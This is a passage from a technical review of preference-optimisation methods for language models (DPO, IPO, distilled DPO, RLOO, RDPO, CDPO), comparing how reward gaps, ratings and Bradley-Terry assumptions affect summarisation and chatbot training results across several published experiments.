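- When the longer summary won 50% of the time or less, all three methods that used reward gaps did significantly better than DPO and IPO. The ensemble was generally best.
- When the longer summary won 70% or 80% of the time, distilled DPO was best and significantly better than DPO and IPO.
- At 60%, close to the oracle's own rate, Fisch and colleagues report no such advantage. This fits their summary that the methods perform similarly on unbiased data.

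Distilled DPO and IPO both use squared error with finite targets, but only distilled DPO has a different target for each pair. Its advantage over IPO on the biased sets therefore can't come just from stopping DPO's gaps from growing without limit, since IPO does that too. The reward model may have helped by estimating how strong each preference was and by correcting labels that did not fit the pattern in the rest of the data.

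IPO also has trouble when comparisons overlap. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, and IPO's target is a gap of $t$ for each pair. The gap between A and C is then $2t$. Adding a comparison in which A beats C sets a target of $t$ for that pair too, and the best compromise reduces its gap to about $1.33t$, so more evidence that A is better shrinks its lead over C. In a small simulation, Fisch and colleagues found that the same extra comparison made almost no difference to pessimistic DPO. A reward model's gaps avoid this conflict because they add up. If A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 1.8, A leads C by 2.0.

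Pessimism contributed less than distillation. It slowed the fall in the probability of both preferred and rejected summaries, but pessimistic DPO did not outperform the methods that used reward gaps.

The ensemble's success also depended on knowing about the length bias. Fisch and colleagues trained its five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the policy's data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training brought no benefit. A developer who doesn't know which bias to correct might therefore gain much less.

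Without an added bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO won 64.2% of comparisons with the reference policy, distilled DPO 65.6% and the ensemble 65.8%. When compared directly, distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2% of the time, so using one reward model's gaps made no measurable difference in that test. The ensemble, which used several reward models and pessimism, had a small lead over DPO, winning 49.7% to 46.9%.

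### How well do these results apply to newer models?

These experiments are dated evidence of how well current models summarise, because the policies had at most 11 billion parameters where the papers give a size, and the judges were early versions of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini. The test has changed little, though. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still trains a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on TL;DR and uses GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the posters' own.

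Those summaries are now easy to beat. When Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, every method they compared won at least 96% of TL;DR comparisons as judged by the reward model, which left little room to tell the methods apart. Comparing two trained policies directly would be more sensitive.

The comparisons between losses may be more reliable than the absolute win rates, but the few tests at more than one model size give mixed results on how the benefit changes with scale. REBEL's lead over iterative DPO barely shrank between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO on TL;DR was 1.2 points with the small policy and 1.4 with the large one, but on HH it fell from 3.1 points to 1.0.

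## Does using the gap improve helpfulness?

On the HH data, using the size of the reward gap made little difference. Soft labels added 2.6 points to DPO-sft in Pandey and colleagues' ablation, and distilled DPO tied with DPO in Fisch and colleagues' direct comparison. Three later experiments on broader sets of chatbot requests gave conflicting results. Matching the gap by squared error did clearly worse than DPO in one and much better in another. In the third, the best results came mostly from combining the gap with the label.

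### Experiments with a known reward

If a method that uses a reward model's scores fails, either the scores were wrong or their size didn't help. Researchers can separate these explanations by treating one reward model as the truth. They use it both to produce the labels and reward gaps for training and to score the trained policies.

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each of 120,000 chatbot prompts. They paired the highest-scoring answer, as the winner, with a random answer, as the loser.

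The table shows how often the judge scored the trained model's answer above the fine-tuned model's on 1,024 new prompts, and how much the mean reward rose.

| Offline loss | 8B: win rate | Reward gain | 70B: win rate | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 0.22 | 81.7% | 0.34 |
| KL loss (RPO), two answers | 69.1% | 0.21 | 78.7% | 0.31 |
| KL loss (RPO), four answers | 70.2% | 0.24 | 77.1% | 0.32 |
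| Squared loss, two answers | 63.3% | 0.16 | 72.1% | 0.24 |
| Squared loss, four answers | 60.1% | 0.16 | 76.1% | 0.27 |

The 8B figures are averages over three runs, with margins of error of at most 1.5 points, so DPO and the KL loss perform about equally at that size. DPO's three-point lead at 70B comes from single runs and could be due to chance. The squared loss is clearly worse at both sizes. Using four answers per prompt did not consistently help, whereas comparing all 32 answers together was the most useful step in BRAIn's ablation.

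DPO and the KL loss may have tied partly because the scale $\eta$ was large, which makes the KL loss train much as DPO does. A gain of only 0.21 in mean reward was enough to win 69% of comparisons, so two answers to the same prompt probably differ by a few tenths of a point, and the best $\eta$ for such small gaps could well be large. Sun and colleagues don't report which value their search selected.

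Whitfill and Slocum ran a similar simulation and got the opposite result for squared error. They scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback with a public reward model that they had fine-tuned on their human willingness-to-pay labels. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, using only the sign of the gap between each pair's scores, and another with Cardinal DPO (CDPO), which has the same loss as distilled DPO, using the gap itself. The same reward model scored both models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

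CDPO's mean reward was about 50% higher than DPO's, on a scale where the starting model scores zero. CDPO scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the two policies' implicit rewards ranked the answers about equally well when the true gap was small, and CDPO's advantage grew with the gap. This is expected from squared error, which puts most of its weight on large gaps.

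### Why the two simulations disagree

Both papers report mean reward, so their disagreement does not come from using different measures of success. In NVIDIA's experiment, the gain in mean reward from the squared loss was about a quarter smaller than the gain from DPO. The two papers' training set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Sun and colleagues | Whitfill and Slocum |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | The model that they then trained | UltraFeedback |
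| Choice of pairs | Best answer against a random one | As supplied in the dataset |
| $\beta$ for the squared loss | Best value between 0.003 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length of training | About 470 steps of 256 pairs | More than 14,000 steps of 4 pairs |
| Reward gain, squared loss against DPO | About 25% lower | About 50% higher |

The choice of pairs may matter most, though neither paper tests this. NVIDIA's procedure already uses the scores to choose pairs, so a mediocre answer is never the winner. Suppose that, of the four summaries from earlier, A scores 2.0 and B, C and D score 0.0, −0.5 and −1.0. If A is always the winner, the gaps are 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and treating them all alike loses little. Random pairs would also include B against C and C against D, with gaps of 0.5, and DPO would push C above D as hard as it pushes A above D. A loss that uses the gap therefore has more to correct when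 pairs are random than when A always wins. This would explain a tie in NVIDIA's experiment, but not why the squared loss did worse.

The source of the answers could have the same effect. Answers that one model writes to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, both strong and weak, so its gaps probably vary more and contain more information.

Tuning could also explain part of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both losses, while Sun and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.01 for the KL loss, of which DPO is a limiting case. A larger $\beta$ makes the DPO loss flatten sooner, so DPO may have had less room to raise the reward in the Mistral experiment. Whitfill and Slocum say that 0.1 worked better than the 0.01 in the recipe they followed, but they don't say for which loss. They also don't report either policy's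 KL divergence from the reference policy, so CDPO may have gained some of its reward by moving further from it.

The Mistral experiment also trained only small add-on modules, and it made about 30 times as many updates on roughly half as many pairs. A policy with less capacity has to fit some pairs less well in order to fit others, so information about which pairs matter is more useful. Running both losses on random pairs from NVIDIA's data would distinguish between several of these explanations.

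Until someone does, NVIDIA's result is the better evidence about well-tuned losses, because NVIDIA used larger models, searched over settings for each loss and repeated its runs at 8B. The Mistral result is a reason to think the gap can help when the pairs were not chosen by score.

### Training on fresh answers

Sun and colleagues also trained online, where the policy generated four new answers to each prompt and the judge scored them immediately. With fresh samples, the squared loss becomes RLOO. The table shows win rates over the fine-tuned model on the chatbot prompts and on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of open-ended requests.

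| Method, four answers per prompt | 8B: chatbot prompts | AlpacaEval | 70B: chatbot prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL loss, offline | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| KL loss, online | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Squared loss, offline | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| Squared loss, online (RLOO) | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |

Training on fresh answers helped with both losses at both model sizes. At 70B it helped even though online training stopped after at most 16,000 prompts, about 13% of the prompts used offline.

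The KL loss beat RLOO by seven to nine points at 70B and by one to three at 8B, though the 70B figures compare only one run of each method. In the KL loss, the weight on an answer is the difference between two softmax shares, so it lies between −1 and 1. RLOO's weight grows in proportion to the reward, so one extreme score can cause a large update. This fits the training results, in which several RLOO runs crashed and the KL loss raised the reward faster while moving the policy away from the reference more slowly.

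Both methods use the size of the reward, so the experiment compares two ways of using it. NVIDIA did not run an online version of DPO, which would have shown whether training on fresh answers using only their ranking works as well. The REBEL experiments made that comparison for summarisation, and the method that used the gap scored about seven points higher than online DPO.

The closest substitute is a test of repeated offline training, in which the model trained in each round became the reference policy and generated new answers for the next. With DPO, the 8B model's win rate rose from 68.0% after one round to 76.1% after two and 83.0% after three. The third-round result is higher than the 78.6% that the online KL loss reached in a single run, although the later DPO rounds also added new prompts. At 70B, three rounds of the KL loss reached about 90% whether the answers within each round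 were fixed or newly generated. In these experiments, renewing the answers raised win rates more than any change of offline loss did.

### When the reward model has to be learnt

The online results depend on having the true judge's scores at every step. A developer who has only labelled pairs must first train a reward model on them. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the preference dataset, repeated the online runs with its scores, and graded the policies with the true judge.

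| Training method | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labelled pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| KL loss, online, learnt reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RLOO, online, learnt reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| KL loss, online, true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |

With the learnt reward model, almost all the gain disappeared. Plain DPO on the same pairs did 13 points better at 8B and 29 points better at 70B. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, which is over-optimisation. The 8B reward model used the Bradley-Terry loss and the 70B one used a regression loss, so neither loss prevented the failure.

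This is evidence against only one way of using a learnt reward model. The reward model was trained on the fine-tuned model's answers, and the online policy then moved towards answers unlike those. Scoring only the answers already in the dataset avoids this problem. Fisch and colleagues did that for helpfulness and found no loss compared with DPO, but also no gain from a single reward model.

The fall in performance helps explain why NVIDIA's own releases relied on strong separate reward models. According to Viano and colleagues, when NVIDIA used RPO for Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, the rating gaps let it train on 300,000 examples without strictly filtering the preferred answers, because a poor answer that beats a worse one gets only a small gap. NVIDIA later trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with RLOO. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training with the KL loss for developers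 who have a strong reward model, and repeated offline training with new human labels in each round for those who can afford them.

### Adding ratings to labels

A developer who has both labels and ratings can use both. In 2026, Viano and colleagues tested several ways of combining them. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, for six tests in all.

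RDPO, which shifts DPO's loss by the rating gap, came first in three of the six tests. ML-RDPO, which adds a squared error to the DPO loss, came first in two, and RPO came first in the remaining one. The label-only methods were DPO, IPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. None of them came first in any test, and neither did distilled DPO, which uses ratings alone.

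RPO's loss depends only on the rating gap, although Viano and colleagues count it among the methods that use both the gap and the label. The winning method therefore used the gap in all six tests and also used the label in five.

The label may not have contributed new information. In the version of UltraFeedback used in the RDPO experiments, the winner of each pair is the answer that GPT-4 rated highest, so the label follows from the ratings. RDPO's lead over distilled DPO must then come from the shape of its loss or from tuning. The loser is a random other answer, as in NVIDIA's experiment, but the gap still helped here. This counts against the idea that pairing the best answer with a random one makes the gap redundant.

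The tuning also favoured the new methods. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each method's trust setting on Zephyr, chose the one with the highest AlpacaEval win rate, and reused it for the other two models. AlpacaEval with Zephyr is also one of the six tests. In both columns, a smaller value means more trust in the ratings.

| RDPO: $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO: $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
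| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Zephyr scored 15.1% before this training, and the standard errors are at most 1.5 points, so only one of the five RDPO settings is clearly better than no training. At $\beta_1 = 1$ and $V = 1$, where the losses are closest to DPO's, both policies did worse than the starting model. This suggests that the learning rate and $\beta$ shared by most of the methods did not suit DPO on Zephyr, and a better-tuned DPO would have come closer to RDPO.

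Further experiments partly answer this objection. Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for three much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that ratings helped more than they did for models with 7 to 8 billion. RPO and RIPO did best on the smallest of the three models, and RDPO on the largest. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best $\beta_1$ was 0.005, which weights the ratings 20 times as heavily as the best setting for Zephyr. Their theory relates the right amount of trust in the ratings to the ratings' accuracy but doesn't account for model size, so a developer can't simply carry the setting over from one model to another.

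### Wrong and missing ratings

How much trust to place in the ratings matters more when some of them are wrong. Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs and trained Llama with RDPO. As the share of swapped pairs rose, the win rate fell quickly at $\beta_1 = 1/40$ but hardly changed at $\beta_1 = 1/10$.

The formula for RDPO gives some idea of why. With $\beta = 0.1$, the offset equals the rating gap when $\beta_1 = 1/10$ and four times that gap when $\beta_1 = 1/40$. The table shows the initial weight that training puts on widening the implicit gap for a pair whose ratings differ by 2.

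| Setting | Correct ratings | Swapped ratings |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1 = 1/10$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $\beta_1 = 1/40$ | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The correct label still has some effect on a swapped pair at the lower level of trust, but at the higher level the wrong rating removes the pair from training almost completely.

Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result for all three models. The two settings did about equally well when there was little noise, and $\beta_1 = 1/10$ did better when there was a lot.

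Both tests left the labels unchanged, so the tests were easier than the situation many developers face. If one reward model supplies both the label and the gap, a scoring error that reverses the order of two answers also reverses the label. RDPO's robustness in these experiments depends on having separate labels that stay correct when the scores are wrong.

Ratings can also be missing, since they are harder to collect than comparisons, but ML-RDPO can still use a pair that has only a label. When Viano and colleagues kept the ratings for only half of the training data, ML-RDPO on Mistral did better than DPO. Another option is to collect simpler labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets a margin for each pair using labels indicating which of two preferences is stronger.

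### Choosing pairs by the gap, then training on order

A developer can also use the gap to decide which pairs to train on and then leave it out of the loss. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, rate each pair by

$$M = |\Delta_r| - |\Delta_\theta|,$$

the size of the reward gap minus the size of the policy's implicit gap. A pair rates highly if the reward model sees a large difference between the answers and the policy does not yet see one. If the implicit gap is 0.5, a pair with a reward gap of 3 has a value of 2.5, while answers like A and B, with a reward gap of 0.2, have a value of −0.3 and would probably be dropped. DPO's implicit gap is zero on every pair before training starts, so in practice they use SimPO's version, which needs no reference policy.

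Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Each model wrote answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model labelled them. They then kept 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and trained with SimPO, which uses only the order of the two answers in each pair. Training on the pairs with the highest $M$ gave a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval than training on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either the reward gap or the implicit gap alone also beat random selection, but by less.

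The absolute values in the formula protect against some of the reward model's errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy's implicit reward scored the right one 5.5 higher. Subtracting the signed gaps would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and put the pair near the top of the list. With absolute values, the result is only 0.7. However, the absolute values also make the formula skip pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right.

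A further experiment shows that a large reward gap is not always enough. Huang and colleagues trained on pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 extra pairs, which they chose in three ways. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Extra pairs | DPO, Llama | DPO, Gemma | SimPO, Llama | SimPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | 35.0% | 56.4% | 28.5% | 53.5% |
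| Model-written prompts, largest reward gaps | 31.4% | 56.0% | 32.6% | 61.0% |
| Model-written prompts, largest $M$ | 35.4% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 60.9% |

With SimPO, the pairs with the largest reward gaps beat the unselected ones by 4.1 points on Llama and 7.5 on Gemma. With DPO, they did almost four points worse on Llama and no better on Gemma. The unselected pairs also came from different prompts, so these differences are not due to selection alone. In the last two rows, which share the same pool of candidates, subtracting the implicit gap helped on Llama and made almost no difference on Gemma.

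Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair whose implicit gap is furthest from its reward gap takes less than half as many steps to reach a given accuracy as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that every answer has its own parameter and that the labels are soft, so the loss already uses the size of the gap. It therefore doesn't explain why selection helps when the loss uses only the order.

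Researchers also disagree about whether large gaps make the best training pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) keeps every pair and adjusts each one's weight in the DPO loss. It attributes its gains on TL;DR to giving more weight to pairs with small gaps, most of which Huang and colleagues would discard.

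## Can a reward model trained on comparisons measure how much better?

A method can use the reward gap as a target, as a weight or as a way to choose training pairs, but in each case the gap has to be roughly right. Most reward models learn only from which of two answers people preferred. Any information they contain about the size of the gap comes from how often people disagree, plus an assumption that people disagree more when two answers are closer in quality.

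### What the gap measures

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about labellers:

1. Every answer has a fixed true score.
2. Each labeller perceives that score plus a personal bias, and always picks the answer that looks better to them.
3. Across labellers, the difference between the biases for two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

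A labeller then picks the better answer unless their bias outweighs the gap, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. So the spread of labellers' biases sets the unit of reward. A gap of 0.2 between summaries A and B is small compared with that spread.

The logistic shape is partly a mathematical convenience. Thurstone's older model uses the normal distribution instead, and the same choices then imply different gaps in reward.

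| Share who pick the better answer | Gap, logistic biases | Gap, normal biases |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.7 |
| 99.3% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 99.995% | 10 | 3.9 |

The overall scale is a convention, but the ratios between gaps depend on whether the model assumes a logistic or a normal distribution. The largest gap in the table is 50 times the smallest under the logistic assumption and about 31 times under the normal one. Ordinary comparisons barely distinguish the two assumptions. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the logistic version predicts that A beats C 88% of the time and the normal version predicts 89%.

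The amount of disagreement between people can also be a poor measure of how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers a response with a typo corrected, and nearly everyone prefers one with a medical error corrected, so both corrections get a large gap in reward. Asking more people would barely separate the two, even though the medical correction matters more.

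### Pooling evidence across pairs

Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, has enough data to estimate each model's score separately. Sun, Shen and Ton cite 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, which takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

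With few comparisons, many reward gaps are undetermined. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, every possible gap between B and C fits the data equally well. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar problem in DPO. Its loss can have several minimisers, and only one gives an implicit reward that increases linearly with the true reward.

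A reward model overcomes the shortage by computing scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair once, and the summaries in each pair differ only in whether they include the poster's question. If people choose the summary with the question 550 times, the fitted model gives that feature a weight of 0.2. If A and B differ only in that feature, their scores differ by 0.2, even though only one person compared them. A neural network works in much the same way but learns the features itself.

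Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, the gaps between the network's scores approach the true gaps in reward as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee is weaker for large gaps, because estimating their size depends on the rare comparisons in which annotators choose the worse answer.

Rankings can recover a good deal of a hidden reward when choices follow the assumed model. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) combined four public image scorers to imitate a hidden fifth. They fitted the combination either to 32 of the hidden scores or to 128 rankings drawn from the Plackett-Luce model, then used it to steer an image generator. Without steering, the images' mean hidden reward was 7.5 points from its target. The combination fitted to scores reduced this gap to 1.3 points, and the one fitted to rankings reduced it to 1.7. Nobody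 knows how well the method would work with rankings from real people, whose choices may not follow the model.

Pooling fails when a network cannot distinguish pairs of different strength. Suppose people would choose the better answer 99% of the time in half of the 1,000 pairs and 55% in the other half, and the network cannot tell the halves apart. The average is 77%, so the network gives every pair a gap of 1.2, although the true gaps are 4.6 and 0.2.

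The training loss also introduces a distortion. *When Distance Distracts* shows that the update from a pair of answers grows with both the error in the predicted preference and the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Two prescriptions that differ by one digit may have very similar representations, in which case training would correct a mistake about them slowly, however much the digit matters.

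### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure importance directly by showing labellers two answers and asking for the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 of these judgements on answers from HH and Chatbot Arena. Labellers said that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer.

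The amounts look sensible in the paper's examples. One labeller valued the difference between a full explanation of data structures and an answer that was just a spreadsheet error message at 6.34. The difference between two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one slightly more formal and informative, was valued at only 0.13.

The dataset comes from only five people, who never had to pay what they offered. Only one person labelled each training pair, and on a small shared sample the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. To make the amounts comparable across labellers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by their standard deviation. This assumes that every labeller's improvements matter equally on average. If one labeller saw mostly medical questions and another mostly questions of style, the division would shrink the medical improvements relative to the stylistic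 ones. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as valuable as one worth $1.

They offer two pieces of evidence that Bradley-Terry models misjudge the size of preferences. The first is that the distribution of amounts is more peaked than a logistic distribution and has thinner tails. However, the Bradley-Terry model predicts how people's valuations of *one* pair vary, and the true gap also varies from pair to pair. Because each pair had only one labeller, the overall distribution mixes these two kinds of variation and can't be used to test the prediction.

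The second comparison is more direct. They trained one policy with DPO on the choices and another with CDPO, their squared-error method, on the amounts. On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit gaps had a mean squared error 56% lower than DPO's. This suggests that the amounts contain information, since pure noise would not have helped. But CDPO trains on this error measure and DPO does not, so part of the difference could come from scale. A policy whose gaps were exactly twice the labellers' amounts would have the same squared error as one that predicted zero every time, even though its gaps would have the correct relative sizes.

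### Training on the amounts

Whitfill and Slocum then tested whether the amounts lead to a better choice of policy. They constructed two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge each policy as a whole. The labeller chose the better answer to each prompt, named an amount for each, and then said which policy they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each set a single number that determined the share of each policy in a mixture. A method was right if it gave the larger share to the policy the labeller preferred.

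If each policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, the DPO loss favours the policy that wins two of the three prompts. The CDPO loss adds up the amounts by which each policy wins and favours the one with the larger total. The two losses can disagree only when one large improvement outweighs two small ones.

CDPO was right in 90.3% of 401 trials and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. They disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. Both counts include 12 trials where the labeller was indifferent, so either answer counted as right.

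This is good evidence that a person's stated amounts help predict their overall preference, but it doesn't show that amounts from different people are comparable. The effect could also be exaggerated. A labeller who has just named three amounts may add them up before giving an overall verdict, and Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results looked promising.

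They also trained a chatbot on CardinalPrefs with the same Mistral recipe as in their simulated experiment. The first five rows of the table show the share of held-out pairs that each policy's implicit reward ranked correctly.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
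| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO ranks no more pairs correctly, but the ones it gets right matter more, and it loses accuracy on style. But the scores are very low. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly, so neither policy learned much about which answers people prefer, and both did worse than guessing on substance. The paper gives no margins of error.

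The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. At 0.25, both got 34.0%, so their implicit rewards misordered about two pairs in three. CDPO was ahead at all three settings on the measure weighted by willingness to pay, but its lead ranged from 4 to 28 points. The experiment is too unstable to show how large the advantage is.

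### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton doubt that a reward model needs accurate gaps. They propose *order consistency* as the goal, meaning that the learned reward ranks any two answers in the same order as the true reward. The Bradley-Terry model tries to solve the harder problem of predicting accurate probabilities, but they argue that this is unnecessary because an increasing transformation of the reward leaves the best answer unchanged.

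This is correct for best-of-n sampling, for labelling pairs in DPO-sft, SLiC or RRHF, and for *contextual bandits*, problems in which a system picks one option for each situation.

The optimal policy under the KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores, not only on their order. Suppose answers A and B score 2.0 and 1.8, $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy writes both equally often. The optimal policy then writes A 1.2 times as often as B. Cubing the scores preserves their order but raises that ratio to almost nine. PPO, RSO and BRAIn are all designed to approach the optimal policy under this penalty. Order is also not enough when a developer adds scores from two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, because cubing one set of scores can change which answer has the highest total.

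A reward model can be simpler if it only has to rank answers. Sun, Shen and Ton train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the other answer, and use the log-odds as the score. In the published version of their paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), they compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in over 12,000 runs on the two halves of HH. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with errors added. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers, though Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

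They tested best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards, but not PPO or gap-matching losses. Their results therefore support their claim only for best-of-n.

They also found that comparing answers to *different* prompts improved the reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. These comparisons could determine the constant for each prompt, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave free. But the labeller was a reward model that scores everything on one scale, whereas a person might find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax.

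### Putting strength into the reward model's training

Developers who do want meaningful gaps can collect information about strength and use it when they train the reward model. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed multiplying the loss by $m$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_r - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta_r).$$

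Here $\Delta_r$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 when labellers call the winner slightly better, better or much better. The table shows how much weight each loss gives to increasing $\Delta_r$.

| Label | Current gap | Ordinary loss | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Much better | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Slightly better | 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
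| Much better | 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With a margin, a stronger preference needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a pair $m$ times in the data, so a stronger preference counts as more votes for the same answer. If everyone chooses the same answer, no finite gap minimises the scaled loss, however many times the pair is repeated.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on about 6,800 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores rose to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively. These gains are in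 ranking, so they do not show that the gaps between scores became more accurate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still uses the scaled loss.

The data preparation may even have made the gaps less accurate. Labellers' agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which labellers disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. This removes noise, but it also removes close calls, from which a Bradley-Terry model learns that some gaps are small.

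Another option is to train on both ratings and comparisons. Zhang et al., in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, report that predicting ratings made their reward model harder to exploit on unfamiliar answers, while the comparisons improved its scoring.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

A labeller's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 may not mean the same thing throughout a dataset. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the strengths, and only within groups where that order is likely to be reliable, such as comparisons by the same person. They sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest and apply the Plackett-Luce model to the gaps:

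$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{\Delta_i}},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the reward gap in the $j$-th strongest comparison. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last, so that every winner should score above its loser. With a single comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ranking the gaps between answers gives more information than ranking the answers. A full ranking of A, B, C and D doesn't show how far apart their scores are. Learning that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B rules out many possible spacings, and enough such facts determine the scores, apart from their zero point and unit.

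Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Ranking pairs by how much the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss, and matched that loss's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by whether people called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because labellers also had to write justifications and fill in other ratings.

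The signal that helped, agreement among people, is what Bradley-Terry models are already meant to estimate from choices. Four votes are a better measure than one of how contested a pair is, but all four people would agree on both the typo and the medical error. Stated strength could separate the two, but it made no clear difference here.

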